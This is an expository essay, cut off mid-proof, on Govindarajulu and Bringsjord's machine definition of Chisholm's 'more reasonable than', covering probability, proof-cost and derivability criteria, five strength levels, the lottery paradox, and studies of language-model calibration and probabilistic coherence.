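# Comparing propositions by probability, proof length or derivability: three criteria of relative reasonableness for artificial agents

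## What it means for one proposition to be more reasonable than another

An artificial agent planning a visitor's afternoon may have to choose between the proposition that the library is open today and the proposition that the café is open today. It has opening hours for one and perhaps only a remark about the other, and the visitor has time for one stop. The choice depends on relative reasonableness, the relation that holds when one proposition is more reasonable than another for a given agent at a given time. We write this relation as φ ≻ ψ, where φ and ψ are any two propositions.

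The relation "more reasonable than" comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who left it undefined. In *Strength Factors*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) proposed a definition for use in machines. It compares two propositions by their probabilities, by the lengths of their proofs, or by how much an agent's axioms would have to change before the agent could prove them.

### Chisholm's undefined relation

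Chisholm's relation "more reasonable than" compares attitudes towards propositions. Someone who considers a proposition can believe it, disbelieve it (believe its negation) or withhold (believe neither). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* gives the example of the theist, the atheist and the agnostic, who take these three attitudes towards the proposition that God exists. The relation can rank any of these attitudes against any other, including attitudes towards different propositions. "φ is more reasonable than ψ" is therefore short for "believing φ is more reasonable than believing ψ". Withholding can be the most reasonable of the three attitudes. For example, a person who sees a small furry animal in the distance may have more reason to believe that it is a dog than to believe that it is not, and more reason still to withhold.

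According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*, Chisholm generally introduced a few unanalysed terms and built an elaborate system of definitions on them. He had a particular reason to do this in the theory of knowledge. Philosophers since Plato have tried to define knowledge as true belief plus some kind of justification, but people ordinarily explain justification by appeal to what someone knows. Chisholm conceded that "know", "evident", "certain", "justified" and related terms might be definable only in terms of one another, so he took one comparative term as given and defined the others from it. *Fundamentalizm epistemologiczny* (Chrudzimski 1998) gives a further reason. Whether a belief is justified is a question about what someone ought to believe, and if Hume was right that no "ought" follows from an "is", a theory of justified belief will rest on some undefined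 evaluative term.

That term changed over the years. Keim (1975), in *Epistemic Values and Epistemic Viewpoints*, lists "more worthy of belief", "more reasonable than" and "epistemically preferable to". Chisholm (1976), in *Knowledge and Belief*, calls the last one undefined.

Chisholm explained "more reasonable than" informally. In the first edition of his *Theory of Knowledge* (1966), the more reasonable of two attitudes is the one that a rational being with purely intellectual concerns would choose. In the second edition (1977), he appeals to an intellectual requirement that everyone who considers a proposition try to believe it if it is true and try not to believe it if it is false. These demands conflict, since somebody who believed everything would meet the first and fail the second, while somebody who withheld judgment on everything would do the reverse. One attitude is more reasonable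 than another when it meets the double requirement better.

Chisholm also gave the relation axioms, in sets that differ somewhat from one work to the next. Chrudzimski reproduces a set of seven from 1980. Versions of the first five had already appeared in "A System of Epistemic Logic" (1973), which Chisholm wrote with Robert Keim. Write Bh for believing h, Wh for withholding h, ¬h for the negation of h, and ⊁ for "is not more reasonable than":

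1. If Be ⊁ Bh and Bh ⊁ Bi, then Be ⊁ Bi.
2. If Bh ≻ Bi, then Bi ⊁ Bh.
3. If Wh ⊁ Bh, then Bh ≻ B¬h.
4. Bh ≻ Bi exactly when B¬i ≻ B¬h.
5. Wh and Wi have the same value exactly when Bi has the same value as Bh or as B¬h.
6. If Bi ≻ Bh and Bi ≻ B¬h, then Wh ≻ Wi.
7. h is identical with ¬¬h.

Axioms 1 and 2 together make the relation behave like a ranking with ties. The relation is therefore transitive, so if e is more reasonable than h and h is more reasonable than i, then e is more reasonable than i. Under Axiom 4, anyone who has more reason to believe h than i has more reason to disbelieve i than h. Axiom 6 concerns withholding judgment. If believing i is more reasonable than believing h and more reasonable than disbelieving h, then withholding judgment on i is less reasonable than withholding judgment on h.

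Axiom 3 is the surprising one, because it implies that withholding is never the worst option. If withholding h were no better than believing h, then by axiom 3 believing h would be better than disbelieving it. If withholding were also no better than disbelieving h, then by the same axiom, applied to ¬h, disbelieving h would be better than believing it. Axiom 2 rules out both being true at once, so withholding is always better than at least one of the other two attitudes. Axiom 3 removes six of the thirteen possible rankings of the three attitudes, counting ties. Chrudzimski admits that the axiom looks questionable but thinks that the apparent counterexamples rely on some practical or moral sense of "better". For example, a walker at a fork in the road, with night coming on, may do better to believe either "left" or "right" than to stand undecided, but this practical benefit is not evidence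 about which road leads home.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a general worry that some of Chisholm's primitive concepts were suspect. His 1966 explanation appeals to what a rational being would choose without explaining when a being is rational. Alvin Plantinga made a related complaint about Chisholm's later work in *Post-Classical Chisholmian Internalism*. Chisholm had come to hold that our intellectual duty is to believe reasonably, so duty could no longer explain what reasonableness is. Chisholm then tried intrinsic value instead. On this account, believing p is preferable to believing q, for a person with certain mental states, when having those states and believing p is better in itself than having them and believing q. Plantinga found this uninformative because love, justice, beauty and coherent belief are all good in themselves, and the account does not specify which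 sort of goodness counts. If I look out of the window and see a tiger lily, it is surely better for me to believe I see a tiger lily than to believe I see a tiger, but "better in itself" hardly explains why.

A more basic problem for a programmer is that the axioms limit which rankings are coherent but still allow a great many. Nothing in the seven lines ranks the library above the café. Chisholm had further principles for choosing between such propositions, including some about perception and memory. According to one, if a person believes that he perceives something to have a property, it is reasonable for him to believe that something has that property. These principles assign grades to kinds of belief, but they give no general way to compare two arbitrary propositions.

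### Axioms, proofs and missing probabilities

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted a precise definition because a program cannot automate the relation without one. They also cite evidence that lay people struggle with raw probability values, and they hoped Chisholm's verbal grades would be easier to follow.

Their definition uses some standard terms from logic. A proposition is something that a person or agent can believe or disbelieve, such as that the library is open, or that Mary believes that Jack believes it is raining. The machine represents each proposition as a formula, a string of symbols built by fixed rules. An axiom is a proposition that the agent accepts without proof as a starting point. The agent's axioms and known facts make up its background theory, written Γ (capital gamma).

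A proof is a finite list of propositions, each of which is either in Γ or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. Suppose that Γ contains "Today is Tuesday" and "If today is Tuesday, the library is open". An agent can list these two propositions and then add "The library is open", using the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". A proposition φ is derivable from the background theory Γ, written Γ ⊢ φ, when there is a proof of φ from Γ. Derivability is relative to Γ, so it can differ from truth when the agent knows too little to derive a true proposition or when a wrong axiom allows it to derive a false one.

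A set of propositions is consistent when no contradiction follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives an example of inconsistent beliefs: a person believes both that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and that she wrote fewer than four. In classical logic, every proposition follows from an inconsistent theory, so such a theory is useless for comparing propositions.

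A probability function gives each proposition a number from 0 to 1, under rules that keep the numbers coherent. For example, "more than six novels" may not get a higher number than "more than five", because the first implies the second. A partial probability function gives numbers to only some propositions. The others have no probability, which is different from having a probability of zero or one half. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume a partial function, Pr. It covers at most the part of their language that has no operators for belief or perception, so it gives no probability to a proposition about what Jack believes.

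### The three criteria and their order

For a given agent and time, the definition amounts to a short procedure:

1. If Pr(φ) and Pr(ψ) both exist, then φ ≻ ψ exactly when Pr(φ) > Pr(ψ). The more probable proposition is the more reasonable. This is the probability criterion.
2. If at least one of the probabilities is missing, but Γ ⊢ φ and Γ ⊢ ψ, then φ ≻ ψ exactly when ρ(φ) < ρ(ψ). The proposition with the cheaper proof is the more reasonable. This is the proof-cost criterion.
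3. If at least one of the probabilities is missing and at least one of the propositions is not derivable, then φ ≻ ψ exactly when δ(Γ, φ) < δ(Γ, ψ). The proposition that needs the smaller change to the axioms is the more reasonable. This is the derivability criterion.

The conditions cover every pair and never overlap, so exactly one criterion applies to any two propositions. This doesn't settle whether verdicts from different criteria fit together into one ranking. In the 2017 paper, the condition is that "one of" the two probabilities is undefined. The sensible reading is "at least one", because "exactly one" would leave out every pair in which both are undefined, and the paper's example of where numbers are hard to get is beliefs about beliefs. The same reading makes sense for missing proofs.

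Because the agent applies the criteria in this order, it compares two propositions by probability only when it has a probability for both. If it assigns φ a probability of 0.99 and has none for ψ, it ignores the 0.99 and uses its axioms instead.

Proof cost, ρ (rho), is a positive number that the agent assigns to a proof. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest basing it on the proof's length, the time needed to compute it, its depth relative to its breadth, or the number of different symbols in it, but they leave the choice open. If a proposition has several proofs, it is natural to use the one with the lowest ρ.

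Distance, δ (delta), takes more explaining. The agent may add a set of propositions Θ to its background theory and remove a set Λ, so long as the result is consistent and yields a proof of φ. Some measure π scores how far the altered theory is from the original, and the distance is the lowest score that any permitted alteration can reach:

δ(Γ, φ) = the minimum of π(Γ, (Γ ∪ Θ) − Λ), over all Θ and Λ such that (Γ ∪ Θ) − Λ is consistent and (Γ ∪ Θ) − Λ ⊢ φ.

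Removing axioms has to be an option because they may contradict φ, and adding φ alone would then make the theory inconsistent. Propositions other than φ can also be added, since a simpler one might be enough to prove φ. As with proof cost, the authors leave π open.

The name "derivability criterion" can mislead, because the criterion applies when derivability fails and then compares propositions by distance. The agent can rank two underivable propositions if one is closer to what it already accepts, whereas derivability alone would leave them tied. A derivable proposition requires no change to the agent's theory, so its distance is zero if, as the authors assume, π gives an unchanged theory a score of zero.

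The example of the library and the café can illustrate all three steps if we vary what the agent knows. Suppose first that the agent has attendance records, from which it estimates a probability of 0.9 that the library is open and 0.7 that the café is. Since both probabilities exist and 0.9 is larger, "The library is open" is the more reasonable proposition, and the agent doesn't look at any proofs.

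Now take away the café's number. The agent's background theory contains four sentences:

- Today is Tuesday.
- If today is Tuesday, the library is open.
- If today is Tuesday, the museum is open.
- If the museum is open, the café is open.

Both propositions are derivable. The proof about the library has three lines, as shown above. The proof about the café has five, because the agent must first establish that the museum is open. Measured by number of lines, the proposition about the library is again more reasonable.

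Without the sentence that links the café to the museum, the café proposition is no longer derivable, so the derivability criterion applies. Let distance be the number of sentences that the agent must add or remove to make a proposition derivable. The library proposition needs no change, so its distance is 0. The café proposition needs one added sentence, such as the missing one, so its distance is 1. The library proposition is therefore still more reasonable.

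The result reverses if we replace the sentence about the library's Tuesday hours with a notice that the library is closed today. Neither proposition is derivable now. To prove that the library is open, the agent would have to make two changes, removing the notice and adding something in its place. To prove that the café is open, it would still need only one. "The café is open" is therefore the more reasonable proposition, but only in the sense that it is closer to what the agent already accepts. The agent has no probability for it, and it might well be false.

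### Five strength levels

A user cannot tell from a comparison between two propositions how strongly the agent believes either of them. To express this strength, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord adopt Chisholm's grades of belief and number them from 1 to 5. Their formal language represents an attitude as a proposition about the agent, such as "the agent believes φ" or "the agent believes neither φ nor ¬φ", so the relation ≻ can compare attitudes as it compares other propositions. The table pairs each level with an everyday example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy or, for the top two levels, from Chrudzimski.

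| Level | Name | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Withholding φ is not more reasonable than believing φ | This thing is red, as it seems to be in doubtful light |
| 2 | Some presumption in favour | Believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ | The Pope will be in Rome on 5 October five years from now |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Believing φ is more reasonable than withholding φ | The President is in Washington today, having been there yesterday |
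| 4 | Evident | φ is beyond reasonable doubt and, for every ψ, if believing ψ is more reasonable than believing φ, then ψ is certain | The sun shone yesterday |
| 5 | Certain | φ is beyond reasonable doubt and there is no ψ such that believing ψ is more reasonable than believing φ | It seems to me that I see something; simple arithmetic |

A proposition is "certain" if it ranks highest in reasonableness, regardless of how confident anyone feels about it, so two certain propositions must tie. Chisholm held that a proposition must be at least "evident" to be known. He placed this grade above "beyond reasonable doubt" because a good guess about the President's whereabouts is not knowledge, and below "certain" because, if knowledge required certainty, hardly anyone would know anything about the world outside their own mind.

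The words "for every" in the definition of "evident" are Chisholm's. The formula in the 2017 paper has "there is" instead, so it requires only some ψ such that, if believing ψ is more reasonable than believing φ, then ψ is certain. Any φ meets this condition, because ψ can be φ itself. Believing φ is never more reasonable than believing φ, so the "if" part is false and the conditional is true. Everything beyond reasonable doubt would then count as evident, and level 4 would be the same as level 3.

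Chisholm kept revising his scale. In 1966 he gave "evident" the definition that he later gave to "certain", and by 1989, as Chrudzimski notes, he had added another grade, "obvious", between the two. Verbal grades for machines also predate the 2017 system. *Epistemically-Qualified Judgment* (Backman 1992) describes a formal system, with algorithms, that generates judgments such as "it is almost certain that" and "it is doubtful that" without using numbers. The 2017 system, by contrast, uses probabilities wherever the agent has them.

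The two lowest levels reverse Chisholm's order. By his third axiom, whatever is acceptable also has some presumption in its favour, so "acceptable" is the higher grade. The Pope example shows why he wanted this order. Believing that the Pope will be in Rome on that day is more reasonable than believing that he will not, since he is there on most days, but withholding is more reasonable still. The proposition therefore has some presumption in its favour but is not acceptable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add the condition that if believing a proposition is better than disbelieving it, believing it is also better than not believing it. From this they prove that level 2 (some presumption in favour) implies level 1 (acceptable), so their scale cannot grade the proposition about the Pope as Chisholm does.

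## A lottery with a trillion tickets: comparing by probability

Under the probability criterion, an agent that has probabilities for two propositions treats the more probable one as more reasonable. This rule is easy to apply to a lottery, since simple arithmetic gives every probability. A lottery is also the best-known case in which an agent that accepts whatever is probable contradicts itself.

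### The paradox and the 2017 solution

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose an agent accepts every proposition with a probability of at least 0.99 and knows that a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so the agent accepts that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 100. If it also accepts any conjunction of propositions it accepts, it must accept that every ticket will lose, which contradicts its knowledge that one will win. Any threshold below 1 leads to the same contradiction if the lottery is large enough.

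Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the paradox to demonstrate their system. Their lottery has a trillion tickets, and their agent knows a complete and accurate description of it. They set out the problem in two strands of reasoning and their solution in two more:

1. The agent believes the description and deduces from it that some ticket will win.
2. Each ticket has a probability of 10⁻¹² of winning. This is lower, they suggest, than the probability that a door from a passing 747 will flatten you if you walk outside a minute from now. You rationally believe that no door will hit you, so the agent may rationally believe that ticket 1 will lose, and likewise for every other ticket. It conjoins these trillion beliefs, adds the description of the lottery, and concludes that no ticket will win.
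3. Now give the beliefs strength levels. The agent is certain (level 5) of everything in the description, so it is certain that some ticket will win.
4. Each ticket is more likely to lose than to win. By the probability criterion, the agent therefore has some presumption (level 2) that ticket 1 will lose, and the same for the others. Reasoning as in strand 2, it reaches a level 2 belief that no ticket will win.

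The agent combines graded beliefs under two rules. The weakest-premise rule gives a conclusion the level of its lowest-level premise. The two-level limit lets the agent combine premises only if their levels differ by at most a set amount, 2 by default. The belief that some ticket will win is at level 5 and the belief that none will is at level 2, a difference of 3. The agent therefore holds both beliefs but cannot combine them to deduce arbitrary propositions from the contradiction.

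The limit blocks some ordinary inferences. Suppose an agent is certain that the library opens on Tuesdays and has only some presumption that today is Tuesday. It should be able to conclude, with some presumption, that the library is open, but it cannot because the two premises are three levels apart.

### How the contradiction returns

In their revised paper, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord prove that a belief at any level is also a belief at every lower level. An agent that is certain that some ticket will win therefore also believes this at level 2. But it also believes at level 2 that no ticket will win. The agent may combine beliefs at the same level, and because these two contradict each other, every proposition follows at level 2.

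The definitions alone cause the same problem. Whatever is certain is also beyond reasonable doubt, so the agent has a level 3 belief that some ticket will win. Levels 3 and 2 are only one apart. A stricter limit that allowed only beliefs at the same level to combine would block this argument but would not affect the theorem.

The agent doesn't have to combine anything for a contradiction to arise. A level 2 belief in φ means that believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ, and a level 2 belief in ¬φ means the reverse. These can't both be true, so the system's description of the agent is itself contradictory, which is worse than describing an agent with contradictory beliefs.

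If the agent can use a level 5 belief at a lower level, the system produces a contradiction. Forbidding this step breaks strand 4, in which the agent infers that no ticket will win from "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on. The inference also needs the premise that those are all the tickets there are. That premise comes from the description of the lottery, which the agent holds at level 5, so the agent cannot combine it with its level 2 beliefs about the tickets. It therefore never derives "no ticket will win", and the system cannot reproduce the reasoning it was meant to make harmless.

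Even the second option leaves a contradiction among the level 2 beliefs. The probability that the first k tickets all lose is 1 − k/10¹², so it falls steadily as k grows. The weakest-premise rule ignores the fall:

| Tickets considered together | Probability that all of them lose | Level 2 belief by the probability criterion | Level 2 belief by the weakest-premise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 10⁻¹² | It loses | It loses |
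| 400 billion | 0.6 | All lose | All lose |
| 500 billion | 0.5 | None | All lose |
| 600 billion | 0.4 | One of them wins | All lose |
| 1 trillion | 0 | One of them wins | All lose |

At 600 billion tickets, the agent has some presumption that the winner is among them and some presumption that it isn't. This conflict arises without any level 5 premise, and it doesn't require many tickets. In a fair lottery with three tickets, tickets 1 and 2 each have a 2/3 probability of losing, but the probability that both lose is only 1/3, so the weakest-premise rule gives the wrong result with only two premises.

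The probability criterion by itself handles the lottery correctly. "Some ticket will win" has probability 1 and "no ticket will win" has probability 0, so the first is more reasonable. The problem arises when an inference rule assigns a level to a conjunction whose probability the agent could calculate. An obvious fix is to use the weakest-premise rule only for conclusions that have no probability. The agent would then believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will, which is close to Kyburg's answer.

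### From probable propositions to reasonable beliefs

Another step in Strand 4 has to connect the probability of a proposition with the reasonableness of believing it. The five levels compare attitudes, but the agent's probability function gives a number to "ticket 1 will lose" and none to "the agent believes that ticket 1 will lose".

The first clause of the definition differs between the two versions of the 2017 paper. The earlier version ranks beliefs by the probabilities of what the agent believes. (The printed formula has the belief in φ on both sides of the relation, but one side must be meant for ψ.) The revised version ranks the propositions themselves, so φ is more reasonable than ψ exactly when φ is more probable. This makes the clause match the other two, which compare bare propositions in both versions, but it removes the connection to belief.

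Taken literally, the revised clause never applies to the comparisons that define the levels, because neither "the agent believes that ticket 1 will lose" nor "the agent believes that ticket 1 will win" has a probability. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that the belief in losing is not derivable from the description of the lottery either, so the comparison would depend on the derivability criterion. If distance is the number of sentences added or removed, the two beliefs would tie, since the agent could reach either by adding one sentence. The trillion-to-one odds against winning would then give no presumption in favour of believing that the ticket will lose.

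The natural remedy is a bridging principle on which believing φ is more reasonable than believing ψ exactly when φ is more reasonable than ψ. Chisholm's convention has the same effect, since it treats the second phrase as short for the first. The principle restores the level 2 belief about each ticket. But level 3 requires believing to be more reasonable than withholding, and the principle can't compare the two, because an agent that withholds judgment on φ is not thereby believing some other proposition about the lottery with its own probability. Probability alone can therefore never raise a belief above level 2, so a proposition with probability 0.51 gets the same level as one with probability 1 − 10⁻¹².

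This is a strange result, since Chisholm's scale puts a good guess about the President's whereabouts at level 3. But the solution to the paradox depends on it. If the near-certainty that ticket 1 will lose were at level 3, it would be two levels below the agent's certainty about the lottery, and the two-level limit would let the agent combine them. Giving very probable propositions a suitably high level therefore brings the paradox back, unless the weakest-premise rule changes too.

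### Kyburg, Pollock and Leitgeb

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* describes an analysis by the computer scientist David Poole of how different systems could react to the lottery paradox. He showed that every theory must give up something desirable, such as the freedom to conjoin any propositions one accepts.

In *Probabilistic Acceptance*, written in the 1990s and posted online later, Kyburg (2013) defends accepting propositions on the strength of high probability alone. The probability required depends on what is at stake. If an agent will only face decisions in which the ratio of possible losses to possible gains lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a probability of 0.75 is practically equivalent to a probability of 1, and the agent may take the proposition for granted. This also suggests how to compare believing with withholding judgment, which the probability criterion cannot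 do. The agent believes φ when no decision it expects to face would lead it to bet against φ.

On this account, the agent may draw any consequence of a single accepted proposition, because a consequence is at least as probable as the proposition it follows from. With several premises, the agent has to count how many it uses. If each of k premises has a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε, whether or not the premises are independent. This is because the probability that at least one premise is false is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities of being false, which is at most kε. In a fair lottery the bound is exact. Deriving a contradiction takes at least 1/ε premises, which here means one for each of the trillion tickets.

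The agent's beliefs are then jointly inconsistent, though it never accepts an explicit contradiction such as "it is raining and it is not raining". Kyburg thought this was normal. A scientist can be sure, for each measurement, that it is accurate to within three standard deviations, and just as sure that a thousand or so measurements will include one that isn't, without knowing which to throw out. An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Kyburg, 2013), describes how he would talk about a lottery whose size just matches his threshold. Asked whether a given ticket will win, he would answer "no". Asked whether two given tickets will both lose, he would answer, "I don't know; but the probability is thus and so."

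I find this the most natural partner for a criterion based on probability, -- 

since the agent's beliefs then keep step with its numbers. The cost falls on long arguments. With a hundred premises at 0.99 each, the bound guarantees nothing about the conclusion.

The philosopher John Pollock took the opposite view, that the agent should not believe of any ticket that it will lose. His theory concerns defeasible reasoning, in which a good argument can lose its force when the agent learns more. A set of arguments suffers collective defeat when each is defeated by another in the set and no undefeated argument from outside decides between them. If two equally reliable people disagree about whether it is raining, you should withhold judgment. The lottery has the same structure. The agent can argue that ticket 1 will lose, but it can also argue that every other ticket will lose and, since some ticket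 will win, that ticket 1 will win. The same is true of every ticket, so the agent withholds judgment on them all.

In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, Pollock also argues for a version of the weakest-premise rule, the weakest-link principle, which holds that a conjunction is as well justified as its least justified part. He denies that justification behaves like probability, because a necessary truth always has probability 1, yet nobody was fully justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. He adds that an agent that lowered a conjunction's justification below that of its least justified part would have to check whether the parts were independent. No algorithm can do this in general, and a reasoner needs its degrees of justification quickly.

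This defence is weak in a lottery, where the agent already has the probabilities and only needs to subtract. But Pollock's principle does less harm in his own system than the weakest-premise rule does in the 2017 system. In Pollock's system, the principle makes the argument that ticket 1 will win, which has a trillion premises, as strong as the argument that it will lose, so the two cancel out. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have a similar rule for combining beliefs, but nothing like this collective defeat to remove the beliefs about individual tickets first.

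Pollock's answer has critics. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* defends the ordinary assumption that people who buy a ticket should carry on with their lives as if they won't win. Kyburg objects that Pollock attributes the paradox to the way one ticket's loss raises the chances of the others, even though many state lotteries produce the same paradox with independent tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* reports Wolfgang Spohn's broader complaint that Pollock's theory rests on intuitions about particular cases and has no independent standard of correctness.

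Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory requires beliefs to be highly probable and lets an agent conjoin them freely, but it restricts what counts as a belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) explains that a belief must stay above the probability threshold when the agent supposes any proposition that it does not disbelieve. If the threshold is one half and the agent has not ruled out any ticket, its belief that ticket 1 will lose is unstable, because supposing that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win lowers the probability of that belief to exactly one half. The same applies to every other ticket, so the agent may believe only that some ticket will win.

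An uneven lottery gives a different result. Suppose Ann holds 90 of 100 tickets, Ben 6 and Cara 4. With a threshold of 0.85, the agent believes that Ann will win, that Ben will lose and that Cara will lose, and it can conjoin these beliefs freely. With a threshold of 0.92, it believes that Ben will lose (0.94) and that Cara will lose (0.96), but not that Ann will win (0.90), although this follows from the other two. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) identifies which thresholds allow free conjunction for a given set of probabilities.

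Stability also depends on which possibilities the agent distinguishes. If it asks only whether ticket 1 will win or lose, its belief that the ticket will lose is stable, even in the trillion-ticket lottery. Some philosophers accept two further constraints: nobody should believe outright that a particular ticket will lose, and nobody should believe anything outright on purely statistical evidence. Staffel (2016) argues that adding these constraints leaves the stability theory "explanatorily idle".

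### Where agents get their probabilities

Few questions come with exact odds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave the probability function unspecified, and an agent built on a language model will often get its probabilities from the model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly on another.

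Stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses two common measures. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The probability criterion uses only the order of two numbers, so it also needs the model to rank propositions correctly. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but it would leave every pair of propositions tied. If a model instead exaggerated all its probabilities without changing their order, it would still rank the propositions correctly.

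In practice, models are often overconfident, and *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, so most propositions would share about five values and many would tie. Replacing numbers with words doesn't avoid miscommunication. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions of likelihood, so people may misread a system's verbal grades.

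A model's probabilities may also be inconsistent with one another. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier tests in which GPT-4's judgments about related events systematically broke the rules of probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested the rule most relevant to level 2, that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1. They used 160 questions about either how two sentences were logically related or how a medical research question should be answered. Each had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs.

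Jev, a model built to return probabilities for such questions, gave a proposition and its negation probabilities whose sum differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, the average difference was 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers read them from the first word of its answer. With the second method, it rejected both the proposition and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Suppose a model gives φ a probability of 0.4 and ¬φ a probability of 0.3. An agent that compares these numbers will judge φ more reasonable, but one that gets only the probability of φ and subtracts it from 1 will compare 0.4 with 0.6 and judge ¬φ more reasonable.

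Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, although exactly one label applied. In a large lottery, the total would exceed 1 by much more. Li and colleagues cite a study of 2.4 million answers in which Jev's probabilities were always multiples of 0.01 and never 0. If Jev gave each of a trillion tickets the minimum of 0.01, the total would be ten billion. It would still rank losing above winning for every ticket, but it would give a ticket in this lottery the same probability of winning as a ticket in a lottery of a thousand.

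Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on a less direct requirement. Suppose a news source has a 0.6 probability of being careful, and its claim has a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim must have a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, so that no model could see its earlier answers. He then compared each model's direct answer for the claim with the value calculated from its other answers, measuring the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In this example, a direct answer of 0.80 would give a gap of 0.34.

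Over 90 items, the average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, equivalent to less than two percentage points each. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of 0.37. Potash reworded some questions to separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26. GLM's answers mostly scattered around consistent values, so averaging several would reduce its gap, but Gemini's inconsistencies mostly remained after rewording.

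Conjunctions were particularly difficult. When a claim was true only if all its parts were, and the evidence came in words instead of numbers, the average gap rose to 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On verbal questions about diagnosing a fault, the same models had gaps of 0.075 and 0.110. Coherent answers can also be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the true value by 0.34 on average, about four times its inconsistency. Still, in every model larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Since measuring the gap doesn't require knowing the right answer, an agent could use it to decide when a small difference between two probabilities is too unreliable to count as a ranking.

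*OptimismBench* (2026) checked whether models ever rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. On 50 English items, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. This test would miss Kyburg's lottery problem, because a model that gave every conjunction the probability of its least probable part would get a perfect score and still conclude that no ticket will win. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) comes closer to testing for the problem, since it includes the invalid inference from "probably φ" and "probably ψ" to "probably φ and ψ".

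An agent with coherent probabilities may not act on them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared the probability at which models chose an action with the threshold in their instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the threshold most closely, ahead of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B. Less capable models often required a higher probability when the prompt described the same choice as a bet.

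The probability criterion treats two equally probable propositions as equally reasonable, even when a model's belief in one is less stable than its belief in the other. Dies and colleagues turned Leitgeb's condition into a stability score. Among the propositions a model does not disbelieve, they measured the share that leave a given belief above the threshold. They estimated the probabilities from the internal activity of 12 language models. The typical score was 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs. A belief's own probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its score. When the researchers matched beliefs by probability and challenged the models in conversation, the less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

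## What Jack believes: comparing by ease of proof

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give "I believe that Jack believes that φ" as an example of a proposition for which precise numbers are hard to get. An agent may still be able to prove such propositions. If it can prove both propositions it is comparing, the one with the easier proof is more reasonable under the ease-of-proof criterion.

### Two proofs about Jack

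Proofs about belief need two rules:

- The perception rule: if someone perceives φ at one time, they believe φ at any later time.
- The consequence rule: if φ follows from things that someone believes, they believe φ at any later time.

"Follows" here means derivable by the system's own rules, including these two, so an agent can reason about Jack's reasoning. If the agent believes that Jack perceives rain, it can conclude that Jack believes it is raining, because the perception rule applies to him too. Both rules are idealisations. Under the perception rule nobody forgets, and under the consequence rule everybody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that normal humans don't do this, and suggest that the consequence rule suits deliberate agents such as organisations.

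Suppose that an agent is planning Jack's afternoon and has three sentences in its background theory:

- The agent perceives that Jack perceives that it is raining.
- The agent perceives that Jack perceives that the library is lending umbrellas to visitors.
- The agent believes that Jack believes that if it is raining, it is cloudy.

It compares its belief that Jack believes the library is lending umbrellas with its belief that Jack believes it is cloudy. Leaving out the times, the umbrella proof has three lines:

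1. The agent perceives that Jack perceives that the library is lending umbrellas to visitors. (Background theory)
2. The agent believes that Jack perceives that the library is lending umbrellas to visitors. (Perception rule, from 1)
3. The agent believes that Jack believes that the library is lending umbrellas to visitors. (Consequence rule, from 2)

The cloud proof has five:

1. The agent perceives that Jack perceives that it is raining. (Background theory)
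2. The agent believes that Jack perceives that it is raining. (Perception rule, from 1)
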